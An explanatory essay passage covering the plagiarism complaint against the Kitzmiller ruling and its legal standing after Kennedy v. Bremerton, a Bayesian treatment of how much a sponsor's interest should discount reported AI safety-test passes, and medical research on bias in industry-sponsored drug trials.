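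### The complaint that Jones copied his findings

A year after the ruling, critics at the Discovery Institute traced the origins of the opinion itself. They announced that Jones had taken 90.9 per cent of his section on science "verbatim or virtually verbatim" from a document by the parents' lawyers. *Weekend At Behe's* (2006), on The Panda's Thumb, quotes their statement. *Aped decision*, a report in WORLD magazine sympathetic to the institute, gives the count as 5,458 of 6,004 words.

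The source was *Plaintiffs' Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2005), which the lawyers filed on 23 November, less than four weeks before the ruling. Comparing the two documents supports much of the complaint. Jones covered the same subjects in the same order as the lawyers' section on science: supernatural causes, the false choice, irreducible complexity, the positive argument for design, the attacks on evolution, the errors in *Pandas* and the lack of peer-reviewed research.

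The wording often matches as well. On methodological naturalism, the lawyers wrote that Dembski "argues that this rule must be overturned if intelligent design is to prosper". Jones wrote the same clause, with "intelligent design" shortened to "ID". The borrowing probably went beyond the section on science. In *Plaintiffs' Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law*, the lawyers called the "historical pedigree" of *Pandas* the most compelling evidence that intelligent design is creationism, and Jones used the same phrase to make the same point.

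In *Jones, Luskin, and Text* (The Austringer, 2007), Wesley Elsberry, who had written the program that compared the *Pandas* drafts, reports his own comparison of the two texts. No more than 70 per cent matched, even with fairly loose settings that counted runs of five words and allowed two skipped words. He also found that only 48 per cent of the lawyers' section on science appeared in the opinion. Elsberry had worked for NCSE and was no more neutral than the Discovery Institute, but he published his matches and source files so that others could check them. Even at 70 per cent, most of Jones's section came from one side's lawyers.

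Lawyers submit proposed findings so that a judge can adopt them, and the school board's lawyers submitted their own. The Discovery Institute cited court decisions that it thought condemned the practice of adopting such findings. *DI's Plagiarism Allegations Against Jones Get Even Lamer* (The Panda's Thumb, 2006) replied that those decisions did not show that Jones had done anything wrong. Bruce Green, who directed a centre for law and ethics at Fordham University, took a position between the two, saying that judges do not typically adopt one side's findings verbatim, though no rule categorically forbids it.

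If the complaint is meant to show that the findings are false, it commits the same fallacy Dembski accused Forrest of. Jones cited the transcript for the testimony behind his findings, and anyone who doubts what he wrote about blood clotting can look up the studies.

The copying does reduce the opinion's value as independent confirmation. Someone who cites both the lawyers' document and the opinion, as though a neutral judge had independently reached the same conclusions about the science, is largely counting one analysis twice. If the lawyers had left out awkward testimony, a judge working from their text might also have missed it. Gillen believes something like this happened, and he calls the opinion more a caricature of the case than a serious treatment of it. The best way to check would be to compare the opinion with the trial transcript, because comparing it with the lawyers' document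 can show only where Jones got his words.

### How the ruling stands after *Kennedy v. Bremerton*

In *Kennedy v. Bremerton School District* (2022), a case about public prayer by a high-school football coach, the Supreme Court declared that it had "long ago abandoned *Lemon* and its endorsement test offshoot". According to Chen (2022), the decision ended both tests. Judges must now interpret the Establishment Clause by looking at historical practices and understandings, so a judge hearing the Dover case today could not decide it by asking what an informed observer would think.

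The Panda's Thumb's *Religious Conservatism on the Supreme Court* (2022) says a court relying on history alone would be unlikely to reach Jones's result. Early American schools were full of religion, and they taught that nature was designed, since that was the best science of the time. But history may not give a clear answer either way. Justice Brennan warned in *Edwards* that it is little help with public schools, because free public education hardly existed when the Constitution was adopted.

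*Kennedy* changed the method but left the earlier rulings in force. The Congressional Research Service explains that lower courts must still follow any Supreme Court decision that applies directly to the facts before them, even one that used the Lemon test. *Edwards* is such a decision. *Epperson v. Arkansas*, the 1968 ruling against a ban on teaching evolution, came before the Lemon test and so never depended on it. Gouzoules expects *Epperson* to keep restraining legislatures and lower courts for now. He also thinks the Supreme Court is unlikely to overturn it soon, because it can be read as stopping government from preferring one religious view of origins to others.

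A dispute in Texas makes that protection look less secure. In *Stone v. Graham* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down a Kentucky law that put the Ten Commandments in public classrooms. Texas passed a similar law in 2025, and a federal appeals court ruled that the state could enforce it (Edison, 2026, *Texas can require Ten Commandments in classrooms, court says*). In August 2026, a group of families asked the Supreme Court to review that decision (Howe, 2026, *Texas families ask Supreme Court to take up challenge to Ten Commandments*). If such a close precedent did not stop the Texas law, *Edwards* might not stop a new law on intelligent design.

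An Oklahoma bill would have required any teacher who covered evolution to teach creationism or intelligent design as well, but it did not pass. West Virginia enacted a law that stops officials from limiting how teachers answer students' questions about scientific theories of the origin of life. Parents who object to evolution may gain more by withdrawing their children from lessons. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the Supreme Court sided with parents who wanted to withdraw their children from lessons that used books with LGBTQ themes. Gouzoules predicts that more parents will ask to do the same for lessons on evolution, and that some schools will teach less of it to avoid the trouble.

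No court has overturned *Kitzmiller*. Americans United (2020), which helped to bring the case, reported on the ruling's fifteenth anniversary that it had faced no significant court challenge. Jones's use of the endorsement and Lemon tests is now a poor guide for other judges, but his findings about the textbook do not depend on either test. Those findings may even matter more now, because a lawyer who can no longer appeal to an informed observer can still argue that *Edwards* applies directly. The best way to do that is to show that a textbook's "intelligent design" is creation science under another name.

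### Truth, belief and public adoption

The origins of *Pandas* helped the court decide whether a public school could recommend the book and its theory in science lessons. They could not show whether the theory was true. Jones wrote that the arguments for intelligent design "may be true, a proposition on which the Court takes no position".

The drafts were a good reason to disbelieve the publisher's claim that it had rejected creationism, because that claim was about its own book. They were no comparable reason to doubt what Behe wrote about blood clotting, which his critics had to rebut with evidence from whales and puffer fish.

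## How much a sponsor's interest should lower belief in a result

Michael Behe's critics could look up the research on blood clotting themselves, so they had little need to consider his motives. Readers of a safety announcement often have less evidence to check. If a developer reports only that its model passed a test, readers have to decide whether to trust the company, and its interests matter to that decision.

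### When the origin of a claim is evidence

In arguing against Barbara Forrest, William Dembski quoted a line from Morris Engel's textbook *With Good Reason* that an idea's origin is irrelevant to its viability. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, points out that if Engel were right, it would be equally wrong to support a conclusion by praising its source. Yet people sensibly do this all the time. For example, someone with good eyesight who sees a cat on a mat from a few feet away in daylight is probably right that it is there, because beliefs formed that way are almost always true.

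We learn less from a bad origin. A magic eight ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is right about half the time. Learning that a belief came from one removes a reason for holding it but gives no reason to think it false. Only a source that is wrong more often than right would give us that reason. Klement calls such sources "anti-reliable", and there are few of them.

Engel's view draws on a distinction between how people arrive at a belief and how they justify it. Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, dates the distinction's wide acceptance to a 1938 book by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. The distinction works well when readers can examine the justification separately, as they could for Behe's claims. But when readers have only a report, the reliability of its source is most of the justification they have.

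Klement also discusses arguments that a belief must be true because its truth best explains why people hold it. An opponent can fairly reply that wishful thinking or pressure to conform explains the belief better. This reply undermines the argument but leaves open whether the belief is true. Readers who trust a developer's announcement make the same kind of argument. They assume the company reported a pass because the model is safe, but the company's interest in the result could also explain the report.

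### A test with one attempt, and with three

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the amount by which a report should change a belief. It is simplest when written in odds:

**odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 leaves belief in the claim unchanged, and a ratio above 1 raises it.

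Suppose a reader thinks a model is as likely to be safe as unsafe, which makes the odds 1 to 1. A safe model passes a test 90 per cent of the time and an unsafe one 20 per cent. An honest tester runs the test once and reports the result. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 90 ÷ 20, or 4.5, so the odds rise to 4.5 to 1 and the reader's belief that the model is safe rises from 50 to about 82 per cent.

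Now suppose the sponsor wants a pass, runs the test three times independently and publishes any pass it gets. A safe model passes at least once 99.9 per cent of the time. An unsafe model fails all three runs 51.2 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so it passes at least once 48.8 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio falls to about 2.05, and belief in safety after a published pass should be about 67 per cent.

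The discount is therefore 15 percentage points. The sponsor has not lied, and its announcement is still evidence of safety, but it is weaker evidence than the same announcement from the honest tester. Klement gives an example of how an extra fact can weaken an inference. A man in a business suit who walks into a convenience store will probably buy something, but we can no longer infer this if he is also wearing a ski mask and holding a pistol.

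The sponsor's stake matters because it gives the sponsor a reason to try again and to keep quiet about failures, though the stake itself does not appear in the calculation. If a company had billions of dollars at stake but only one attempt, watched by outsiders, its result would deserve no discount for selective reporting. Three attempts would not help a sponsor either if the model gave the same answers every time. Readers should therefore ask how many real chances the sponsor had to get the result it wanted, including chances to change the questions, the scoring or the version of the model.

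A commenter on *What Evidence Filtered Evidence*, an essay on the website LessWrong, uses a game show to explain why the reporter's rule matters. A contestant picks the first of three doors, one of which hides $100,000. The host opens the second door, and the room is empty. The contestant could see this empty room under any of three rules, and whether switching helps depends on which one the host follows. If the host always opens an unpicked door with an empty room behind it, switching to the third door wins two times in three. If the host opens the second door whatever is behind it, the first and third doors are equally likely to hide the money. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the right one, the contestant should keep the first door.

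### When the report is worth nothing

The more attempts a sponsor makes, the less informative its announcement of a pass becomes. After five attempts, a published pass should leave belief in safety at about 60 per cent, after ten at about 53 per cent, and after twenty at barely more than 50, because by then an unsafe model would almost certainly have passed at least once too. Total disbelief is appropriate here, in the sense that readers should ignore the announcement and keep their earlier belief. They should not conclude that the model is unsafe, because a safe model would also have produced a pass.

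Yudkowsky's essay *The Bottom Line* describes an extreme case. Two boxes are for sale, one of which contains a diamond, and a "clever arguer" agrees to argue for the box whose owner pays more. The arguer writes down the conclusion first and then looks for signs that support it. Yudkowsky writes that this written conclusion "is evidence only of which owner paid the higher bid".

That is right about the conclusion, but the case the arguer makes can still be informative, because some false claims are hard to support. Suppose an unsafe model passed the test only once in a thousand runs. A sponsor could then try ten times and publish any pass, and the likelihood ratio would still be about 100. When unsafe models rarely pass a test, a pass can remain strong evidence despite a good deal of selective reporting, but on an easy test even a little may make a pass uninformative.

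The cost of finding favourable evidence also affects how much that evidence should count. Sanchirico's *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties* models a legal system in which a party's cost of producing evidence depends on how it has behaved. In the original example, a safe model needs 1.1 attempts on average to get a pass and an unsafe one needs five. If each attempt were expensive enough, the developer of an unsafe model might give up before getting a pass, and a published pass would regain some of its value as evidence.

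### Results that hurt the sponsor

A sponsor that reports a failure is making an admission against interest, a statement that harms whoever makes it. The sponsor with three attempts reports a failure only if all three fail. That happens 0.1 per cent of the time with a safe model and 51.2 per cent with an unsafe one, so a reported failure should lower belief in safety to about 0.2 per cent. One failure reported by the honest tester would lower it only to about 11 per cent.

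This is why an interested party's concession can be more persuasive than the same statement from someone neutral. Scott Minnich, testifying for the Dover school board, conceded that irreducible complexity tests evolution and not design. His concession helped the parents' lawyers more than the same statement from one of their own witnesses would have.

Readers can still be wrong about what the speaker wants. In the discussion of the diamond boxes, another commenter imagines an arguer who is paid by the owner of one box to make a ridiculous case for the other. Similarly, a company's report that its model is dangerously capable is an admission only if the company would have preferred the opposite finding. If the company hoped to impress investors with the model's power, readers should discount the report as they would any other boast.

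### Publishing all three runs

Suppose the sponsor publishes all three results instead. The likelihood ratio for the set is the product of the separate ratios, 4.5 for each pass and 0.125 for each failure:

| Passes in three runs | Likelihood ratio | Belief in safety |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91 | 99% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 72% |
| 1 | 0.07 | 7% |
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.2% |

A sponsor with one, two or three passes could truthfully announce that its model had passed. The 67 per cent in the earlier example is an average of those three cases, weighted by how often they occur. Readers who have the full data can see which case applies, so they no longer need the average. They also do not need to know what the sponsor wanted, or to discount the result because of it, since the ratios depend only on how safe and unsafe models perform on the test.

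In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Yudkowsky (2007) calls this effect "screening off" and illustrates it with a garden sprinkler. The sprinkler is on for a tenth of the night, and when it is on, the pavement is slippery 90 per cent of the time. Someone who knows only that it is night should therefore put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9 per cent. Someone who knows the sprinkler is on should put it at 90 per cent, whether or not they also know it is night. In the same way, a speaker's credentials add little once listeners know the whole argument and can follow it.

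Yudkowsky accepts that the replacement is never complete, because an expert is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out. The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that speakers rarely give their full technical case and often present only a small part of what convinced them. Similarly, a sponsor might run a test six times and publish three results as though they were all. The published data would not reveal the omission. Unless somebody records the runs as they happen, the reader is again relying on the sponsor's word.

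Even complete data may come from a test that the sponsor chose because it was easy. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who can choose how to investigate but must report the full outcome. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge convicts anyone who is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent, and the prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. The prosecutor's best plan is an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Each incriminated defendant then has a 50 per cent chance of being guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict all 60.

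The judge knows exactly what the prosecutor has done and reasons correctly, but reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same as if the judge had acquitted everybody without an investigation. Full publication therefore removes the need to trust a sponsor's reporting, but readers still have to check whether the test distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones. If unsafe models passed 80 per cent of the time, an honestly reported pass would have a ratio of only 1.125.

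Interested parties have long tried to solve this by agreeing on the procedure beforehand. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) quotes a challenge that the physician Jan Baptiste van Helmont made to rival doctors, published in 1662. The two sides would divide 200 or 500 poor patients by casting lots, van Helmont would treat one half without bloodletting, and each side would stake 300 florins on having fewer funerals. Nobody knows whether the contest took place, but casting lots would have stopped either side from picking the healthier patients, whom both wanted.

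### Silence and competition

Economists have studied what readers can learn from parties who can withhold evidence but not fake it. They call these situations persuasion games, and Milgrom's *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) applies them to sellers deciding what to reveal about their products.

Readers can treat a sponsor's unpublished results as evidence of failure. Suppose everyone knows that a sponsor ran three tests, and it publishes only one pass. A sceptical reader assumes the other two were failures and puts the probability that the model is safe at 7 per cent. A sponsor with two passes will want to show both, which raises the probability to 72 per cent, and a sponsor with three will want to show them all. The sceptic can therefore end up with the full data even though nobody forced the sponsor to publish.

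In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) asked when this kind of scepticism is enough. They found that a decision maker who thinks strategically, and who knows both the relevant variables and what the parties want, may not need competition between the parties to bring out all the relevant information. The conventional view was that competition would bring it out, but they found that it generally isn't sufficient if the decision maker lacks that knowledge or sophistication, though it helps when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

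Both conditions are hard to meet in AI testing. A reader who doesn't know that the sponsor ran the test three times cannot treat two missing results as failures. If a developer wants a model to look safe and an advocacy group wants it to look dangerous, competition between them should bring out both the passes and the failures. Competition will work less well where they want the same answer. For example, if both gain from making a model look powerful, neither has much reason to publish evidence that it is weak.

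### What happens when readers expect selection

Di Tillio and colleagues model a researcher who wants an evaluator to approve a treatment. The treatment's effect is either 0 or 1 in Milan and, separately, either 0 or 1 in Copenhagen. A patient's health without treatment is also 0 or 1, and all these values are equally likely. A treated patient's score is their health without treatment plus the effect in their city, but the evaluator cares only about the average effect across both cities.

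An honest researcher treats one patient in one city and reports the score. A selective researcher treats one patient in each city and reports only the higher score. The evaluator knows which kind of researcher is reporting and adjusts accordingly:

| Reported score | How often, honest | Average effect inferred | How often, selective | Average effect inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 0.75 | 44% | 0.71 |
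| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 50% | 0.38 |
| 0 | 25% | 0.25 | 6% | 0 |

The selective researcher gets the top score more often but receives less credit for each score. Whether the researcher benefits depends on how demanding the evaluator is. An evaluator who requires an expected effect of 0.6 approves more often than under honest reporting, so the researcher gains. An evaluator who requires 0.73 would approve a score of 2 from an honest researcher but rejects the same score from a selective one, so the selective researcher can never win approval and the evaluator misses worthwhile treatments. Di Tillio and colleagues call this a "credibility crisis", and both sides would benefit from rules that made selection impossible. AI developers may therefore have a selfish reason to accept such rules, if their audience is sceptical enough.

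Selection sometimes helps the evaluator. An evaluator who requires an effect of 0.6 does better with the selective report than with the honest one, because the selective researcher has looked at two cities. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) extends the comparison to other kinds of data and finds that selection can make an experiment more or less accurate when readers anticipate it. It helps, for instance, when the random error follows a bell curve. University of Copenhagen's *Strategic Sample Selection Benefitting a Decision Maker* gives the example of an examiner deciding whether to let a candidate choose questions from a larger batch. These comparisons are between selected data and the same amount of randomly chosen data. The evaluator would do better still by seeing both cities' scores.

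The models assume that evaluators adjust correctly, but real evaluators may not. Degan, Li and Xie (2019) had people play the researcher and the evaluator in an experiment also titled *Persuasion Bias in Science*, like the 2017 paper. The researchers behaved as the theory predicted, but the evaluators departed from it significantly, and the researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate the evidence. In the original model manipulation sometimes backfires, so the result suggests that people do not discount selected evidence enough to deter manipulation.

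### If nobody knows the size of the bias

Outsiders rarely know how many times a sponsor ran a test, but the calculation can still give them a range. If the sponsor could have run it anywhere from one to ten times, a published pass should leave belief in safety between 53 and 82 per cent. A reader who applies no discount is also guessing, because taking the pass at face value means assuming that the sponsor would have published a failure.

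Dziuda's *Strategic Argumentation* considers listeners who cannot tell whether an adviser is honest or has an agenda. Such listeners can allow for both possibilities. Suppose the tester is equally likely to have run the test once and reported the result honestly, or to have run it three times and published any pass. A safe model would then lead to a reported pass about 95 per cent of the time, and an unsafe one about 34 per cent. Belief in safety should be 73 per cent after a reported pass and about 7 per cent after a reported failure. If the tester were certain to be selective, belief after a reported failure should be far lower, at 0.2 per cent. An admission against interest therefore has its full force only when listeners are sure that the speaker would have hidden the bad news if it could.

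Readers can narrow the range by asking the sponsor how many runs there were, and by comparing sponsored results with independent ones, as medical researchers have done for drug trials. If they can do neither, they can only report the whole range. A regulator that needs 90 per cent confidence does not need to narrow the range, because even a single run, honestly reported, would not provide that much confidence.

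### Partisan discounting

People can also cite a sponsor's interest to dismiss results they dislike. Yudkowsky warned in his essay about the boxes that calling an opponent a clever arguer can itself be a clever argument, if the speaker only wants to keep an existing belief.

One protection is to apply the same arithmetic to every sponsor. An advocacy group that wants to show that the model is dangerous might run the test three times and publish any failure. A safe model would fail at least once 27 per cent of the time, and an unsafe model 99 per cent. After the group announces a failure, belief in safety should be about 21 per cent, compared with 11 per cent after a failure reported by the honest tester. If the group instead announced that the model had passed every time, belief in safety should rise to 99 per cent. Anyone who discounts the developer's passes but not the group's failures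 needs evidence that the two sponsors behave differently.

A consistent reader's possible beliefs after the announcement, weighted by their chances, must also average to the belief held before it. Before the sponsor with three attempts announces anything, there is a 74 per cent chance of a pass, which would raise belief in safety to 67 per cent, and a 26 per cent chance of a failure, which would reduce it to almost nothing. The weighted average is the 50 per cent the reader started with. No reporting rule could justify thinking the model less safe whichever result is announced, so a reader who would do that is not discounting for bias. Readers can guard against this by writing down, before the result comes out, how much each possible announcement would change their belief.

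The odds form also separates a reader's opinion of the sponsor from their earlier opinion of the model. Two readers who start with 20 and 80 per cent confidence that the model is safe can agree that the sponsor's pass has a ratio of 2.05, which raises their confidence to 34 and 89 per cent. They still disagree about the model, but accusing the sponsor of bias won't settle that, because both have already allowed for that bias in the ratio.

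## What medicine found about company-sponsored trials

Medical researchers can estimate how much sponsorship matters because companies and public bodies both fund many trials of similar treatments. Hróbjartsson's *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)* reports that industry funds about 40 per cent of all trials and 69 per cent of drug trials.

### The size of the effect

In 2017, Cochrane, an organisation whose researchers collect and pool medical studies, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. For it, Andreas Lundh and four colleagues gathered 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The risk ratio for favourable results was 1.27, meaning that company-sponsored studies had results favouring the company's product 1.27 times as often as other studies did.

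| What the reviewers compared | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness that favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Conclusions that favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms that favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

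The reviewers graded the evidence as moderate for results on effectiveness, low for conclusions and very low for harms. The confidence interval for harms is too wide to show even the direction of the effect.

The reviewers also looked for flaws that might explain the difference. Company studies were no worse at randomising patients or keeping track of them, and the reviewers found no difference in selective reporting of outcomes. Company studies did better at blinding, which means keeping patients and staff from knowing who receives which treatment. The reviewers concluded that there is an industry bias that standard checks cannot explain.

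How much to discount a company's result depends on why company trials come out favourable more often, which a risk ratio of 1.27 doesn't show. Suppose half of all new drugs work, and an independent trial favours a working drug 80 per cent of the time and a useless one 20 per cent. Half of independent trials would then be favourable, and a favourable result would raise the probability that the drug works from 50 to 80 per cent. About 64 per cent of company trials would be favourable. If all the extra favourable results came from useless drugs, the probability after a favourable company result would be 63 per cent. If the whole difference arose because companies tested better drugs, perhaps by dropping weak candidates early, it would be 91 per cent, higher than after an independent trial.

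The reviewers wrote that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, but a comparison of this kind can't show that sponsorship is the cause. The mismatch between results and conclusions is harder to explain innocently, because a better drug would improve both.

### How a sponsor can shape a well-run trial

A company can randomise and blind a trial properly and still make choices that favour its drug:

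- Question: it can study the benefit its drug is most likely to show, in the patients most likely to respond.
- Comparator: it can test the drug against a weak rival instead of the best existing treatment.
- Dose: it can give the rival drug at too low a dose, which makes it look ineffective, or too high a dose, which makes it look toxic.
- Outcome: it can measure several outcomes and present the one that came out best as the main one.
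- Analysis: it can try different statistical adjustments or groups of patients and report the most flattering.
- Publication: it can leave a failed trial unpublished or omit side effects from the report.
- Wording: it can draw a more favourable conclusion than the results justify.

Jonathan Sterne, an epidemiologist at the University of Bristol, considers the choice of comparator and missing results the main problems. The leading example in his 2013 slides for a Cochrane debate, *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source*, is the painkiller rofecoxib. Merck, which sold it as Vioxx, paid for the VIGOR trial comparing it with an older drug, naproxen. In the results published in 2000, patients on rofecoxib had fewer ulcer complications but about five times the risk of a heart attack (confidence interval 1.7 to 14.5). The authors suggested that naproxen had protected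 the heart. Eleven of the 13 principal authors had financial ties to Merck, and the other two worked there.

In 2001 Merck announced in a press release that it "reconfirms favourable cardiovascular safety" for its painkiller Vioxx. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after a trial showed an increased cardiovascular risk. An estimated 80 million people had taken it by then.

Sterne thinks Merck's interests probably influenced the choice of naproxen. If so, the choice did not work entirely in Merck's favour, because a comparison with ibuprofen might have hidden the danger to the heart. A pooled analysis in 2006 linked high doses of the painkillers ibuprofen and diclofenac, but not of naproxen, to vascular problems. The published paper included the figure that should have worried doctors, but interpreted it in a way that made it look harmless.

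Sometimes the worrying results are missing altogether. Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) point out in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* that a reanalysis of Study 329, a company-sponsored trial of antidepressants, revealed serious side effects that the original report had left out. Sterne believes that researchers pooling the published trials of the influenza drug Tamiflu almost certainly missed negative ones. Such omissions could make the pooled estimate too favourable even if each published trial was sound.

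### How doctors react to a sponsor's name

In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues tested whether doctors take sponsorship into account. They approached 503 American internists, specialists in adult medicine, and 269 (53 per cent) took part. According to NEJM Clinician, each doctor read summaries of trials of three imaginary drugs, for high blood fats, diabetes and angina. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous each trial was (low, medium or high) and what the summary disclosed about funding. Each summary mentioned no funding source, named the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), or named a drug company with financial ties to the lead author. The combinations of drug, rigour and disclosure gave 27 versions (Darrow 2012, *When Do Doctors Discount Clinical Trial Results?*).

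The doctors recognised good methods and were most willing to prescribe drugs tested in rigorous trials. But they discounted company-funded trials, even large and well-designed ones. They were half as willing to prescribe a drug after a company-funded trial as after an NIH-funded one.

This agrees with an earlier experiment in which readers of the medical journal *BMJ* received one of two versions of an article on shingles. Readers found the article less believable when its authors declared that they worked for a fictional drug company, according to *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility*.

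Two later experiments found no clear discount. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) randomised 354 of the 605 French general practitioners they contacted. They took summaries of 75 real company-funded trials, all with favourable conclusions, and hid the drug names. Each doctor read one summary and rated their confidence in its conclusion from 0 to 10. Some versions disclosed no interests, some named the company, and others also listed the authors' ties to it. Compared with the version with no disclosure, confidence was 0.2 points higher when the summary named the company (interval −0.6 to +1.0) and 0.4 points lower when it also listed the authors' ties (interval −1.3 to +0.4).

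The researchers had designed the experiment to detect only a large effect, half a standard deviation, so a modest discount could have escaped them.

Tijdink and colleagues emailed 1,566 Dutch psychiatrists about an invented antipsychotic, "vinquerine". Of the 880 who opened the email, 395 (45 per cent) completed the survey. Each read a summary that reported either success or failure for the drug and either disclosed company funding or did not. Respondents rated credibility at an average of 4.64 out of 10 with the disclosure and 4.76 without it. The confidence interval is consistent with disclosure lowering credibility by at most about half a point.

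The same psychiatrists rated their agreement that drug-company funding harms the validity of research at an average of 6.9 out of 10. Those who agreed most strongly were no more likely to mark down the company's trial, so doctors can evidently believe in sponsor bias without applying that belief to a particular study.

The psychiatrists did rate successful results as less credible than unsuccessful ones, by 0.81 points. That could be a reasonable allowance for researchers' tendency to publish successes, but the unsuccessful version also reported serious side effects, which may have affected the ratings. The gap did not depend on who paid for the trial. A company that reported its own drug's failure gained no extra credibility, even though the report went against its interests.

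Differences in design may explain much of the conflict between these experiments. The doctors in Kesselheim's study knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding disclosure, so they may have reacted to the disclosure for that reason. The French and Dutch doctors did not know what the researchers were testing. The Dutch summary also described a weak trial, with no blinding and only four weeks of follow-up, so readers already had reasons to distrust it. Since companies fund most drug trials, doctors who saw no funding note may have assumed that a company had paid.

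### "Believe the Data"

Kesselheim's team thought that a trial's rigour, not its funding, should be a primary determinant of its credibility. Jeffrey Drazen, editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published the experiment, argued in an accompanying editorial, "Believe the Data", that doctors should judge a study by its design, not its sponsor, as BioCentury's *NEJM editor* (2012) reported.

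*Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) appeared as a reply on NEJM's website the same day. It defends the doctors who rated the company trials lower, because a summary, or even an eight-page article, can't cover every decision about a trial. A trial could look rigorous to readers who didn't know, for instance, that the company had withheld a negative study or swapped the main outcome for one with a larger effect.

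The reply is more convincing when readers have only a summary, as the doctors in the experiment did. Drazen was thinking of the full study report, and a careful reader of the published VIGOR paper could have noticed the heart attacks. But careful reading could not have revealed the missing Tamiflu trials.

The interests of both sides in this dispute are also open to question. Thomas Benzoni, a doctor commenting on the reply, alleged that Drazen's journal takes industry money and profits from selling reprints. Another commenter, William DeMedio, wrote that governments have motives of their own, such as saving money. The doctors in Kesselheim's study trusted NIH trials most, and it would be fair to ask whether they had considered NIH's own interests.

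### Whether funding is a bias in its own right

The same disagreement arose over the tool that Cochrane's reviewers use to rate trials. Since 2008 they have marked each trial as having a high, low or unclear risk of bias in areas such as randomisation, blinding and selective reporting. Lisa Bero, later a co-author of the 2017 review, wanted to add funding to the list, and Sterne opposed it.

In *Evaluation of the Cochrane tool for assessing risk of bias*, Jørgensen, Paludan-Müller and colleagues (2016) set out Bero's case that funding fits the definition of a bias, that studies have measured its effect, and that the tool's existing items fail to capture that effect. Bero argued that overlap with other items was no reason to leave funding out, since risks of bias need not be mutually exclusive. Bero also argued that funding can matter even when companies have paid for every study of a treatment,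 which leaves reviewers with no independent studies for comparison.

Sterne answered that experienced professionals usually run company trials and follow detailed written procedures, and that there is little evidence that these trials use worse methods or involve more fraud than others. Marking the published Tamiflu trials as biased would not reveal the results of the unpublished ones. Sterne wanted reviewers to search trial registries, protocols and regulators' files for missing results, and to compare each drug with all the available alternatives, not just the one the sponsor chose.

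The 2017 findings are consistent with both Bero's view and Sterne's. Bero can cite the conclusion that standard checks miss the effect. But Sterne would have predicted the same thing, because a check of how well researchers ran the published trial would also miss an unpublished trial or a badly chosen comparator.

Sterne better explains where the bias comes from. Marking down every company-funded trial would also treat one with public data and a protocol fixed in advance the same as one with neither. But reviewers often lack the information needed to find bias directly. Jørgensen and colleagues examined ratings of 1,242 trials and found that reviewers had marked at least one area "unclear" in 89 per cent. When reviewers lack that information, the sponsor's identity is still a useful warning.

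Sterne proposed that every Cochrane review should display and discuss conflicts of interest, and that reviewers should search harder for unreported results when a company dominates the evidence.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Cochrane's approach is now close to that position. The current version of its risk-of-bias tool, RoB 2, covers five areas, and *The Cochrane risk of bias assessment tool 2 (RoB 2)* lists no separate one for funding. Under the standards in Cochrane's *Assessing risk of bias*, using a risk-of-bias tool is mandatory, while addressing conflicts of interest is "highly desirable". Even so, Lundh and Hróbjartsson reported that 28 of 100 Cochrane reviews had included funding or conflicts of interest in the bias rating.

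They have since led the development of a separate tool, described in *Development of a Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)* (Lundh, Boutron and colleagues, 2025). Reviewers using TACIT answer guidance questions about a trial's funders and its main academic researchers, then decide whether the trial as a whole gives "notable concern". They also record whether they had enough information to judge. They can then pool the results with and without the trials of concern and see whether the answer changes. This is better than a fixed penalty because reviewers can check in the data whether the sponsor made a difference, although they can't do so if every trial has the same sponsor.

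Reviewers can use an unpublished version of Cochrane's *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)*. A paper on it was due for submission in early 2026, and Cochrane held a training session on the tool that February.

Researchers in other fields want to go further. *Reviewing ecosystems of evidence*, a paper on how businesses affect health, argues for treating conflicts of interest like any other risk of bias. It cites an overview of research on youth vaping in which the only review rated "high" confidence had clear links to a tobacco multinational. The example shows that a company-linked review can satisfy a checklist, but not that the rating was wrong.

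*A science-based agenda for health-protective chemical assessments and decisions* (Woodruff, Rayasam and colleagues, 2023) recommends that regulators account for financial conflicts when they assess chemicals, and that manufacturers pay for the safety data. These recommendations are compatible because a company can pay for a study without controlling it.

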